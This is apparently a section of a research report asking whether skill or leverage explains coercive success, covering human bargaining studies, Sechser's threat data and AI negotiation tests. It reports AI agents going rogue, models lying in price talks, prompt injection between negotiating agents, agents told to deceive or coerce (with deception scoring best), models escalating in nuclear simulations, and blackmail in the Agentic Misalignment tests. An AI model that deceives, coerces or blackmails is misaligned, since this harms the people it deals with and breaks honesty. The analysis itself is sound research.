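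Researchers interviewed in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* drew different lessons from the incident. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks the more immediate danger comes from people who deliberately give capable agents the tools and access to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, was more worried that agents from several developers keep choosing routes their operators haven't authorised. Mitchell's concern is closer to the view that coercion depends on means. Hobbhahn's is about whether an agent will try such things, which is separate from whether it could make anyone give in.

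## What skill adds to given means: experiments with people and conflicts between states

One could measure the effect of a negotiator's skill by sending twenty people in turn to bargain with the same council for the same water owner. Since all of them would have the same wells behind them, any consistent differences between their results would come from the negotiators. One could measure the effect of the wells by sending the same negotiator each time and changing how much of the town's water her client controls. Psychologists can make both comparisons, though usually with small sums of money at stake. Far more is at stake when governments threaten each other, but researchers cannot give different foreign ministers the same army and compare their results.

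### Negotiators in the same position

For decades, reviewers of the research concluded that personality made little difference to how well people negotiated. Most of the studies they relied on tested whether a particular trait predicted better deals. A researcher who chose the wrong trait would have found nothing, even if some negotiators were much better than others.

In 2008 the psychologist Hillary Anger Elfenbein and her co-authors had people negotiate with several partners in turn to see whether the same people kept doing well. Stable differences between people accounted for 46% of the variation in the objective value of their results. Few of the many traits the researchers measured predicted who would do well. Some people therefore seem to be better negotiators than others in the same position, although it is hard to say why.

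The share of variation that skill explains, such as 46%, depends on how much everything else varies. Suppose differences in skill spread the price of Aruna's house by about £2,000 either side of the average, and luck and other influences spread it by slightly more. Skill then accounts for 46% of the variation. If some sellers also have generous rival bids and others have none, and this alone would spread prices by £4,000, skill accounts for only 16%, although its effect on the price is still about £2,000. Economists who can explain most wage settlements from market conditions alone may be studying negotiators who differ in skill as much as Elfenbein's did, but whose positions differ far more.

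The Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management and Negotiation* reports that highly intelligent people in the Elfenbein study created more value than others but claimed slightly less of it for themselves, so their own results were no better overall. Creative people likewise found good trade-offs without finishing above average. Similarly, in research from 1998, cognitive ability made no difference when people had a fixed amount to divide, but it clearly raised their joint gains when such gains were possible.

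This weakens the inference that a clever negotiator will be a capable coercer, because a coercer needs to claim value and gains little from being good at creating it. It doesn't refute the inference, since a negotiator's skill may lie in things that intelligence tests don't measure. One of these may be the ability to read other people's feelings, which doesn't seem to require goodwill. The Program on Negotiation says that selfish negotiators appear quite capable of detecting a counterpart's emotions when they stand to benefit.

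Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013) pooled earlier studies and found that intelligence, emotional intelligence and several personality traits each predicted some negotiation outcomes, contrary to the old view that individual traits are irrelevant. But in *Individual differences in negotiation*, Elfenbein (2021) described the results as relatively weak compared with the common intuition that such differences matter a great deal. She explains this partly by the fact that every negotiation involves two people, who choose each other and form expectations of each other. Someone who does well against most people may do badly against one of them. In *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues used twins to separate a negotiator's general ability from her fit with a given counterpart. For a coercer with a single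 target, such as the only council in town, fit may matter as much as general ability.

### Negotiators in different positions

Changing negotiators' alternatives affects the terms they get more predictably than changing the negotiators themselves. Experimenters often randomly assign some people a good rival offer and others a poor one or none. Random assignment makes the two groups about equally skilled on average, and those with the good offer generally get better terms, as the bargaining formula predicts.

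Alternatives also affect whether people negotiate at all. *Mind the First Step* reports that people with more bargaining power than the other side had an 81% chance of opening a negotiation, compared with 58% for people with less. The stronger group had a 62% chance of going on to make a request, compared with 27% for the weaker group. These figures cover only the start of a negotiation, not its outcome. But they suggest that a person in a strong position gets more practice and has more successes, which other people could easily mistake for talent.

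The same research found that sadness affected the chance of opening a negotiation only among people with more power. For them, one extra point on the sadness scale reduced the chance from 81% to 62%. This resembles the earlier illustration in which A's bargaining weight made no difference until A had a weapon, although the parallel is loose because sadness is not a lack of skill. A negotiator's personal qualities may matter most when she has something to bargain with.

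In these experiments the weaker party can nearly always walk away no worse off than before, so the results show how much a good alternative helps a negotiator rather than the effect of being able to harm someone.

### A gate on a shared road

Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss gave people that power in 1960. As Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Resource Dilemma Games* (2016) describes the experiment, pairs of women each ran an imaginary trucking company, Acme or Bolt, and started with $4. A player earned 60 cents whenever her truck reached the far side of the map, minus one cent for every second the trip took. The short route included a one-lane stretch where one truck had to back up if the two met. Each player also had a long road of her own, but she lost 10 cents every time she took it.

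In some pairs neither player had a gate. In others Acme alone controlled a gate across the short road, so she could shut Bolt out, and in the rest each player had one. Deutsch and Krauss found these average results over 20 trips:

| Who had a gate | Acme | Bolt | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | +$1.22 | +$0.81 | +$2.03 |
| Acme only | −$1.19 | −$2.87 | −$4.06 |
| Both | −$4.07 | −$4.69 | −$8.75 |

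Without gates, the players soon learned to take turns and made a profit. When only Acme had a gate, she finished $1.68 ahead of Bolt, a bigger lead than she had without it, but she lost money instead of making a profit. When Bolt had a gate too, both did even worse, as the two trucks sat facing each other while the costs mounted. Bolt's ability to retaliate did not make Acme more careful.

A player who never bargained and drove the long road every time would have lost $2.00 in 20 trips. Bolt lost more than that when only Acme had a gate, and when both had gates each player lost more than $4.00. Bargaining theory cannot explain this result, since it holds that nobody should settle for less than her no-deal payoff. The players accepted these losses partly to avoid giving in. *The Face of Bargaining* reports experiments with a two-person game and the same three arrangements of threats. It found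 the same order of results and discusses them in terms of people's need to keep "face".

*The Face of Bargaining* also tested whether talking would help. Pairs who were allowed to talk did no better than pairs who could not. When the experimenter made them talk, the only pairs that improved were those in which just one player could make threats. Letting people talk doesn't make them good negotiators, and the players probably used the time to repeat their demands. But the result shows that conversation can fail to repair the damage that threats do, even when both sides would gain from an agreement.

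Nobody selected the players for skill, so these experiments mostly test what means achieve for ordinary people. On average, being able to hurt the other player left the owner of a gate worse off. A skilled Acme might have offered to open the gate as soon as her own truck was through, which would have delayed Bolt by a few seconds and spared both players a fight. Many pairs learned to manage their gates better as the game went on. This supports the view that skill determines whether means produce any gain, but the players without gates needed skill even less.

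The sociologist Linda Molm studied another way people fail to profit from their power. In her experiments, participants earned money by exchanging benefits with partners through computers, and some could also take earnings from a partner. They seldom did, even when they could hurt the partner much more than the partner could hurt them. Molm attributed this to the risk that a punished partner would retaliate or stop providing benefits.

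Yet punishment worked when people used it consistently. Molm had some participants deal with a programmed partner that regularly punished them for withholding benefits, and they began to give more. Punishment can also be very effective in games about contributing to a group, but it provokes anger and retaliation. So some of the people who did not use their power to punish were probably giving up gains that a bolder and more consistent person would have made. Whether this counts as a lack of skill depends on what they had to lose, since someone who gets most of her income from a partner may be wise not to risk his retaliation.

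### Threats between states

Governments have more at stake than 60 cents a trip, and they have advisers. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, compiled 210 episodes in which one state demanded that another change something material and threatened force if it refused. He left out threats made during a war, threats to rebel groups, and threats without a clear demand. The targets complied in full in 87 cases, or 41%. He then compared success rates for different kinds of challenger, his word for the state that makes the threat:

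| The challenger | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Spent less | 47 | 60% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18% |
| Had no such advantage | 177 | 46% |
| Mobilised troops or made a show of force | 162 | 50% |
| Did neither | 48 | 13% |
| Was a democracy | 65 | 40% |
| Was not a democracy | 145 | 42% |

The results in the top half of this table are surprising if greater means produce compliance. Challengers that outspent their targets failed nearly two-thirds of the time, and those that spent less succeeded more often than not. Only six threats by nuclear states against non-nuclear ones worked. Sechser thinks that, of these six, only the Soviet threat to France during the 1956 Suez crisis could plausibly have hinted at using nuclear weapons.

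The figures on shows of force give more support to the importance of material means. Governments that moved troops or held manoeuvres succeeded four times as often as governments that did neither. An unarmed state can't send this signal, however clever its leaders are. Democracies did no better than other states, which is evidence against the theory that elected leaders can make their threats more credible simply by making them in public. Some scholars expect this effect because an elected leader who backs down from a public threat will suffer at home.

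Sechser warns that these simple comparisons can't replace an analysis that takes several factors into account at once. A government that mobilises probably also cares more about the dispute, and the target may be responding to that. He also counts a threat as a success only if the target met the main substance of the demand, so the success rate measures how often challengers got what they asked for, not how much they got. A state that asked for three provinces and got two counts as a failure, even though it gained more than a state that counts as a success for getting the fishing permit it asked for.

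### Why strong states ask for more

In Sechser's bargaining model, power mainly affects the size of the demand. If coercers know their targets' limits, a stronger coercer demands more than a weaker one, but both get what they ask for.

Strength affects the success rate only when the coercer is unsure what kind of target it faces. In the earlier example of a war with even chances, the coercer could safely demand 0.6 of the prize or gamble on 0.8, which only a weak target would accept. Let t and w be what a tough and a weak target would lose by fighting, and c what the coercer would lose. The coercer does better to gamble if the chance that the target is tough is below

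(w − t) / (w + c).

This threshold is 50% when the losses are 0.1 for a tough target, 0.3 for a weak one and 0.1 for the coercer. If the coercer thinks its target is 55% likely to be tough, it makes the safe demand and always succeeds.

If the coercer buys more tanks, it would win 60% of the time and lose only 0.04 by fighting, while a tough target would lose 0.12 and a weak one 0.36. The safe demand rises to 0.72, the risky one to 0.96 and the threshold to 60%. The 55% chance of a tough target is now low enough to justify the gamble, so the coercer demands 0.96 even though the target will probably refuse. Becoming stronger raises the coercer's average payoff from 0.60 to 0.74 but cuts its success rate from 100% to 45%.

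The example also allows a comparison between means and one kind of skill, the ability to tell a tough target from a weak one:

| | Can't read the target | Reads the target perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Even chances in a war | 0.60, never refused | 0.69, never refused |
| Stronger army | 0.74, refused 55% of the time | 0.83, never refused |

The stronger army adds 0.14 whether or not the coercer can read its target, and reading the target adds 0.09 with either army. These numbers are invented, and others could produce a different ranking. Whatever the numbers, a coercer who reads targets perfectly is never refused, while one who builds a stronger army may be refused more often. Strong states could therefore have a low success rate and still have gained more from their threats than anyone else.

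The model also implies that coercers ask less of targets they believe to be tough, so threats against such targets succeed more often. A historian who sees a government give in might conclude that it was weak, when the coercer may have kept its demand small out of fear. A proper test of the model would have to compare the size of each demand with what the target could have been made to give up, which success rates alone don't show.

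In this account, a strong coercer whose demand is refused made a reasonable bet and lost. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, instead attributes the refusal to the coercer's mistake. He argues that military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate the reputation a target loses by giving in, and so to offer the target too little compensation. On this view, strength makes a state worse at judging what the other side loses by conceding, which negotiators are supposed to be good at.

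Both explanations fit the Finnish crisis of 1939. Stalin thought Finland would not dare to fight, and passed up several chances to accept Finnish counteroffers. His threat failed although he had the means to carry it out, and the war that followed forced Finland to give up more land than he had first demanded. It is less clear whether Stalin misread the Finns or took a reasonable risk, given how weak their army looked from Moscow.

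### Weak states that bargain well

Researchers on negotiation have collected cases in which weak states did better than their size would suggest. In *Power and Tactics in International Negotiation* (1988), William Habeeb separates a state's total resources from its power over the issue in dispute, which depends on its alternatives, its commitment and how far it can get what it wants by acting alone. He treats tactics as separate from both. One of his cases is the cod wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. Britain had a large navy and Iceland had a few patrol boats, but the boats could cut the nets of British trawlers, and Iceland could threaten to close a NATO base on its soil. In 1976 Britain accepted Iceland's 200-mile fishing limit.

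Icelandic ministers deserve some credit for seeing that Britain's allies would care more about the base than about cod. But they could use this insight only because Iceland had a base to threaten. Equally skilled ministers in a landlocked country would have had nothing similar to use. In this report's terms, Iceland had few means in general but plenty of leverage over Britain for this demand.

William Zartman and Jeffrey Rubin's *Power and Negotiation* (2000), a collection of case studies, found that unequal parties tended to reach agreement more easily than equal ones, which were more likely to get stuck defending their status. It also found that weaker parties seldom behaved submissively and often borrowed strength from outsiders. Getting outside help takes persuasion, so skill does seem to have given the weaker side something it lacked. However, editors who choose cases for being instructive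 will include more resourceful small states than a random sample would.

The talks between the United States and Iran are a more recent example. In June 2026, three months after the start of a military campaign against Iran, President Trump said that the United States had "all the cards". Brewer (2026), in *Negotiating an Age of Conquest*, argues that the United States was struggling to turn its military superiority into the terms it wanted. She recalls a remark attributed to the Taliban, that the Americans had the watches but the Taliban had the time. She points out that each party to a negotiation can refuse, so the ability to hold out for better terms often matters more than material power.

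Brewer concludes that Washington needs more negotiating expertise and should take negotiation more seriously. Part of her evidence supports this. After the American victory at Yorktown in 1781, talks with Britain stalled over boundaries and progressed only when the two sides met directly and considered their longer-term interests. The army had already won its battle, so the change was in how the negotiators used that position. But the treaty also gave Britain good trading terms, so it is a better example of finding joint gains than of coercion.

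Brewer's point about holding out is weaker evidence for the importance of skill than it seems. The Taliban could wait because they lived in Afghanistan and cared more about who ruled it. They were patient and could live tolerably without a deal, and no American diplomat, however skilled, could have changed that. Diplomats have more control over timing. Brewer observes that American leaders often turn to negotiation only when they want to leave a costly war, by which time the other side knows it can wait. A government that opened talks earlier, while its army could still do more harm, would make better use of the same means.

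### Bad play or the wrong game

In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), Baldwin called it "the paradox of unrealized power" when someone with great resources fails to get results. He used card games to contrast two explanations. In the first, the player had good cards but played them badly, as when people said that the Arabs had the tanks but didn't know how to use them, or that the Americans had the bombs but lacked the will. In the second, the player had a splendid bridge hand but was playing poker.

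Saying that a negotiator played badly credits skill, because it implies that a better negotiator would have won with the same leverage. If the criticism is that the negotiator was playing the wrong game, it implies that nobody could have won much with that leverage and that only different leverage would help.

Baldwin favoured the explanation that actors with large resources fail when those resources don't suit the dispute. He argued that whether a resource gives power depends on whom its owner wants to influence and about what, just as whether an architect has enough bricks depends on whether he is building a birdhouse or a cathedral. Aircraft with nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack, but they couldn't rescue the crew of the *Pueblo*, an American ship that North Korea had seized. Power over one matter is hard to exchange for power over another, unlike money, which is useful in almost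 any market. Some resources even become a handicap in the wrong dispute. For example, a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with nuclear attack would certainly lose.

Sechser's nuclear cases look like an example of this. Getting a small country to change its tariffs or hand over an island is rarely worth a nuclear strike, so nuclear weapons add little leverage to such demands and may make giving in more humiliating for the target. But a critic of the governments making these demands could reply that a competent state would not have relied on nuclear weapons.

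That reply shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. Good players choose which games to join, so a negotiator who threatens the county without noticing that her client's wells frighten the town but not the county is playing the wrong game because she is a bad player. Baldwin's list of the most widely useful resources raises a similar problem, since it includes a reputation for making credible threats and promises alongside money, time and information. Like a well, a reputation is something its owner has, but the owner may have earned it through years of skilful dealing.

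A single historical case can seldom show whether skill or material leverage explains the outcome, because we see only what one set of leaders did with the means they had in one situation. In Vietnam, the United States had more bombs than it could use and still failed. Perhaps its leaders misjudged how much North Vietnam would endure, and shrewder ones would have got a better settlement with the same aircraft. Or perhaps no amount of bombing could have made North Vietnam abandon a goal it valued so highly. Either explanation, or a mixture of the two, is consistent with what happened. The same is true of the Iranian talks that Brewer describes.

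To separate the effect of skill from that of means, a study would need to change the player and keep everything else the same, as Elfenbein did in her exercise, or keep the players and change their means, as Deutsch and Krauss did with their gates. The closest real-life case is a new government that inherits a dispute. But elections also change what the country wants and how long the other side expects to wait, so a better result under a new foreign minister might not be due to the minister's skill.

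### Threats that never enter the record

*Coercion, Survival, and War* points out that in theory American coercion should always succeed, since the United States should choose it only when it expects the target to give in. In practice it often fails because policymakers make demands that don't match their threats, including demands so severe that the target would endanger itself by conceding them. Such mismatches are faults of judgement, so the number of failures doesn't measure how weak the means were.

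Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, apply similar reasoning to nuclear weapons. Governments know roughly what each side's weapons can do and take this into account when deciding whether to start a crisis, so an observer may learn little about who will give way by comparing arsenals. Downes and Glaser expect a large nuclear advantage to affect the outcome mainly when governments did not consider it in that decision. They put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%, higher than the 18% in Sechser's comparison, though the two sets of cases differ.

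Some targets also concede before anyone threatens them. Suppose that a strong state and a weak one each have 100 disputes with their neighbours. In 60 of the strong state's disputes, the neighbour expects a threat and concedes before one is made. The strong state makes threats in the other 40, where the neighbours are more stubborn, and succeeds in 14. The weak state's neighbours concede without a threat in only five disputes. Because the weak state knows its limits, it makes threats in just ten others, over matters the neighbours hardly care about, and succeeds in six. A dataset of threats would show a success rate of 35% for the strong state and 60% for the weak one, close to the rates that Sechser found, even though the strong state got its way in 74 disputes and the weak one in 11.

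Sechser accepts that the most effective deterrent threats may never need stating, because everybody knows what an invasion would bring. He thinks the problem is smaller for the threats he studied, since a target can hardly comply with a specific demand that nobody has made. This is a fair point about a demand for a particular island, but it is less convincing when the target already knows what the coercer wants, as the council might after the water owner has complained about his zoning for ten years.

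Economic sanctions provide some evidence that the missing cases are different. Many attempts to coerce with sanctions end at the threat stage, and these have brought larger concessions than attempts in which a government imposed the sanctions. Someone who studied only imposed sanctions would therefore underestimate what the power to impose them can achieve.

Skilled coercers can disappear from the record in the same way. A coercer who reads targets well will drop demands they would refuse, and may win acceptable ones with a hint that no historian can identify as a threat. The explicit ultimatums that fill the datasets probably overrepresent poor judgement, so it is hard to use them to estimate how much a good negotiator or a large army adds.

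## What skill adds to given means: tests of AI systems

Researchers can run the same AI system through the same negotiation hundreds of times and keep full transcripts, whereas they can't rerun the crisis of 1939 with a better Soviet negotiator. They can replace the model to see what skill adds, or keep the model and change its leverage. Most tests so far compare models, and only a few give a model any way to hurt the other side.

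These tests also have to separate ability from willingness. A language model's developer may have trained it not to threaten anyone, so a model that makes no threats may be bad at coercion, or good at it but unwilling.

### How well AI systems bargain

In PieArena, the negotiation test described earlier, Zhu and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-5 bargain with business students at the end of a negotiation course. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, where one side could gain only at the other's expense, GPT-5 took 60% of the surplus on average. In 40 negotiations over a job offer, which had several terms to trade, the students took 54%, although a lead that small could easily be chance. They had just received special coaching for the job-offer negotiation.

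The property negotiations are better evidence about coercion because they were purely about claiming value. Unlike the highly intelligent people in Elfenbein's study, GPT-5 seems good at both claiming value and creating it. Two copies of it negotiating another job offer reached 96% of the largest possible surplus, compared with 87% for pairs of students. The students all came from one American business school, so GPT-5 might do worse against professional negotiators. However, Zhu and his co-authors cite research suggesting that trained students perform about as well as professionals.

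An AI judge estimated a lie rate of about 40% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and about 11% for xAI's Grok 4. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied about twice as often when price was the only issue as when there were several, perhaps because a claim about a rival bid is hard to check. Models that lied more than their opponents took a slightly larger share of the surplus, about two percentage points more for a typical gap in lying, so most of what made a model good at bargaining was something other than lying.

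Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a supplier. Only the buyer knew how much demand there was for the product, and the two had to agree on a quantity and a payment. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the best attainable surplus, before counting the cost of delay. But they took about three rounds on average, while bargaining theory predicts 1.25. Under the delay costs that Liang and Xu assumed, this slowness wasted between 21% and 34% of the best attainable surplus.

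The division of the surplus depended on which company made the model. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models, 50% for Google's and 40% for OpenAI's. Alibaba's strongest model was otherwise highly capable, but it kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the other two companies' strongest models. A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to how much it will claim from a given opponent, as is also true of people.

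Skill had a modest effect on prices in retail negotiations. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers whose agents were weaker than the seller's tended to pay about 2% more than buyers whose agents were equal to the seller's. But 2% of the price can be a larger share of the surplus. On Aruna's £60,000 house, it would be £1,200, or 6% of the £20,000 surplus to be divided between her and Mohan.

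Some agents also accepted deals that were worse than no deal. The weakest models in Liang and Xu's study agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. Stanford HAI describes an agent that bought an iPhone for $900 when its user had hoped to pay $500. The argument that coercion needs means assumes that the target will refuse anything below its no-deal payoff. A target that can't work out that payoff, or that treats any agreement as a success, may accept less than that even from a bargainer who has no means of harming it. This is exploitation rather than coercion, since nobody has threatened the target, but the target still loses money.

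### Whether they use a stronger position

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, kept the model the same and changed the strength of its position. The seller of a house would accept $225,000 or more, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Pairs of people typically settled at $230,000. The researchers then had each of four OpenAI models negotiate with a copy of itself, and changed the prompts to give one or both sides a better or worse alternative to a deal (BATNA) and less or more time pressure.

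A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one, and a strong buyer should pay less than a weak one. These were the median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the models could talk freely and knew the details of the house:

| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
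| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

Only GPT-4.1-mini did better from a strong position than from a weak one, and only when buying. In five of the eight comparisons, the price was the same in both positions. With o4-mini, a seller in a weak position got $8,700 more than one in a strong position.

More leverage would have helped these models little, since they didn't use what they had. The bargaining formula assumes that both sides know their no-deal payoffs and act on them. Noticing that you can do without a deal, and asking for more because of it, is part of negotiating skill, and a negotiator who can't do this gets little from a strong position.

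All four models were small and older than the strongest ones Zhu and Liang tested. Shah and his co-authors conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but their sample is too narrow to support this, and GPT-5's results against the students suggest otherwise. Stronger models may also neglect their BATNAs, but PieArena didn't test this because it didn't vary the BATNAs.

Liang and Xu's models did respond to one kind of advantage, patience. Their prompts specified how patient each side was, and differences in patience accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the design could explain. This is what bargaining theory predicts. The models may have responded more to patience than Shah's models did to BATNAs because they were more capable, or because Liang and Xu gave them payoff formulas that included patience as a number, so using it took only calculation.

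A firm that uses an agent can also choose how patient the agent is. For example, a manufacturer that loses money every day it waits for parts can instruct its agent to bargain as if waiting cost nothing. If the supplier's agent takes this patience as given, it will concede more, so the instruction alone gives the manufacturer an advantage. Schelling described human bargainers who similarly send a representative with instructions that he can't change. The manufacturer still bears the real cost of any delay, so the most patient setting isn't always best. Liang and Xu found that the best setting varied with the model and with whether it was buying or selling.

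Like the experiments that gave people better or worse rival offers, neither of these studies gave anyone the power to cause harm.

### Warm and dominant agents

Instructions can change an agent's manner as well as its patience. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then negotiated with one another about 120,000 times over a chair, a tenancy and a job. (MIT Sloan reports more than 180,000 negotiations for the version later published in a journal.) Every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so the agents differed only in their instructions.

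Warm agents, whose instructions stressed friendliness and empathy, reached agreement more often than cold ones. When they reached agreement, they claimed less of the value, while dominant agents claimed more. In the tenancy and job negotiations, warm agents still earned more overall because fewer of their negotiations failed.

In a hypothetical example, a warm agent that closes 90% of its negotiations and takes 45% of the surplus in each deal averages 40.5%. A dominant agent that closes 70% and takes 55% averages 38.5%. Now suppose that an agent also loses 10% of the surplus whenever a negotiation fails, as it might if it had to carry out a threat. The warm agent's average falls by one point and the dominant agent's by three, so the gap between them grows from two points to four. A style that often ends in deadlock therefore hurts a coercer more than an ordinary bargainer, who can walk away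 without further loss.

The competition involved no threats, so it doesn't show whether a warm agent could make a credible one. The measure of warmth was also indirect, since another language model scored the instructions for warmth and an author checked some of the scores. Established negotiation theory didn't explain some of the tactics, including prompt injection, in which an agent slips instructions into the conversation for the other agent to follow. The nearest equivalent between people might be hypnosis. Prompt injection takes away the target's choice, so it is closer to brute force than to coercion.

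### Winning at Diplomacy without persuading people

The board game Diplomacy lets players use force as well as words. Cicero, a program Meta presented in 2022, played it well enough that newspapers praised its skill at negotiation and trickery. Its command of language was far below that of current models, but researchers have studied the sources of its success unusually closely.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games between Cicero and experienced players, and Cicero won 20. That slightly overstates its superiority, because copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 places and would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally good. But for each of the seven countries, Cicero also finished with more territory on average than people did.

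To measure persuasion, the researchers asked players to enter their planned moves before each round of talks. They counted a player as persuaded if he then made an unplanned move that someone else had suggested. Cicero's suggestions persuaded people 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other people. Cicero also broke its promises less often than people did, although human players thought it lied more. The software that detected persuasion made mistakes, and turns lasted only ten minutes, but neither easily explains a twofold difference.

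Another of their experiments comes close to varying means while holding skill constant. Copies of Cicero played 180 games against one another, and only some of them could send messages. Playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 extra supply centres, the territories that decide the winner. Since every player was the same program, this advantage came from France's starting position. The most useful form of communication was worth about 0.2 centres, which could have been chance. However, Cicero may have responded poorly to its own messages, and people who talk well might have gained more from talking.

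Cicero's victories over people at Diplomacy can't be due to greater means, because the seven countries start with similar forces and Cicero played all of them. It won through skill at moving armies and fleets. People who debate whether negotiating skill or leverage matters more tend to overlook this tactical skill. A player who knows where to put an army can take a province whether or not he can persuade anyone to give it up, and his threats will also be more effective because his opponents know what he could do next.

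### Coercing another agent over a meeting time

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, gave AI agents ways to cause trouble for others and told the agents to use them. In one test, two agents arrange a meeting for the people they work for. The researchers instructed the first agent to get its preferred time by persuading, deceiving or coercing the second. For coercion, they gave it tools that could cause trouble for the second agent or for a person in the scenario. The second agent received an alert whenever the first used these tools, so it knew that the threats were real.

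The first agent scored 1 if it got its preferred time, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a costly one or no meeting. Without any instruction to influence the other agent, it got its preferred time in only 2.7% of runs. The last column below gives the range in which its average score must lie, since some runs ended at other times:

| Instruction | Preferred time | No meeting | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
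| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% | 0.36–0.51 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% | 0.70–0.78 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% | about 0.54 |

The agent got what it wanted about twenty times as often through coercion as through ordinary negotiation. But an agent that settled for an acceptable time in every run would have scored 0.5, so coercion brought hardly any net gain. Failed talks left both sides worse off, as did the standoff between the two trucks on the one-lane road.

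The talks under coercion were limited to eight turns instead of twelve, so some that failed might have succeeded with more turns. If half of the failed talks had ended with an acceptable time, the coercer's average would have risen to about 0.65, a real improvement on 0.5 but still lower than the average with deception.

Most of the failures involved one target, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to propose a compromise. The first agent could put pressure on the target, but it usually held out for its preferred time and got nothing. The strong states Sechser describes also failed more often when they demanded more, but they at least had reason to think the risk was worth taking. A more skilful coercer with the same tools would have accepted the compromise whenever the target looked unlikely to move further.

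Six models each acted as the coercer against three targets, making 18 pairings. Coercion improved the coercer's score in nine pairings and reduced it in seven. Deception improved it in 15 and reduced it in none. Every coercer had the same kind of tools, so the differences between pairings came from the models, including how willing they were to make threats and how the targets responded.

The experiment can't show how much the tools contributed, because only the agents that received them were told to coerce. To find out, researchers would have to give the same model the same instruction with and without the tools. If a model without tools got its preferred time in 40% of runs by making empty threats, the tools would account for only about 14 of the 53.5 percentage points. If it succeeded in 5% of runs without them, they would account for nearly all of its success. The first result would support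 the view that a skilled bluffer needs no means, at least until the targets learned to check.

It is also unclear what a threat means to an AI agent, which may not value anything in the way a frightened person does. Smith and her co-authors reply that agents still depend on tools and have tasks to complete, so others can interfere with things that affect their choices. That seems enough for coercion in a practical sense. But an agent that doesn't mind failing at its task would be hard to coerce, however great the coercer's means, even where a person might give in at once.

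### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulation in which the players could make far larger threats. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

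Payne observed opponents' responses to 268 actions at the nuclear level, a category that included alerts and threats as well as attacks. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of these actions. When an action went as far as using tactical nuclear weapons, they de-escalated only 18% of the time and more often escalated in return.

Whether these figures count against the view that means produce compliance depends on how often opponents de-escalated after ordinary military moves. If they did so after 10% of those moves, a nuclear threat would have made them more likely to back down, but if they did so after 40%, it would have made them less likely to. The response rate also doesn't show whether a threat prevented a worse attack.

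The models may also have been unusually hard to coerce. The game offered eight ways to concede, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. When they de-escalated, they only became less aggressive. Payne suggests that training may have left them able to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A target that never concedes will resist any coercer, however skilled or well armed, so it is a poor test of what either skill or means can do.

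Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline, despite a nuclear advantage of 57% to 43%. It usually announced restraint and then showed it, and its opponents began to treat pushing it further as safe. Under the compliance condition, it could do enormous harm, but its opponents acted as if the probability that it would do so was close to zero. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 escalated much further and won six out of eight. Payne concludes that capability brings no strategic benefit unless others believe that its owner will use it.

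Four games is a very small sample, and the deadlines came with different scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change. A nuclear lead also didn't make a country stronger overall, because one country had better technology and the other had stronger conventional forces. And a player could win by force without making its opponent give in. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack, which a random accident built into the game turned into all-out war. GPT-5.2 won by destroying its opponent, whereas a coercer wants its opponent to survive and comply.

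The games show that means can be useless to a player whose opponents don't expect it to use them. But every player had nuclear weapons, so the games don't show whether a player without means could have won by seeming determined. Claude Sonnet 4, which won all six games it played without a deadline, came closest to managing its credibility as Schelling recommends. It usually did what it had announced when little was at stake, and often went further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved. This gave its opponents reason to worry about what it would do next only because it had the means to act.

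### Ability and willingness to threaten

GPT-5.2 had the same abilities in the games it lost as in those it won. How far it would escalate seems to have changed, so its record in games without deadlines is a poor measure of what it could do.

Other tests give a model the means of coercion to see whether it will use them. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues placed compromising information about a person where a model would come across it. Smith and colleagues cite this work as showing that advanced models have resorted to blackmail in hypothetical settings. Because the experimenters supplied the information, a model that uses it shows that it is willing to make a threat, but not necessarily that it has any special skill at bargaining. A much weaker model could send the same message. The test also doesn't show whether a real person would give in to the threat.

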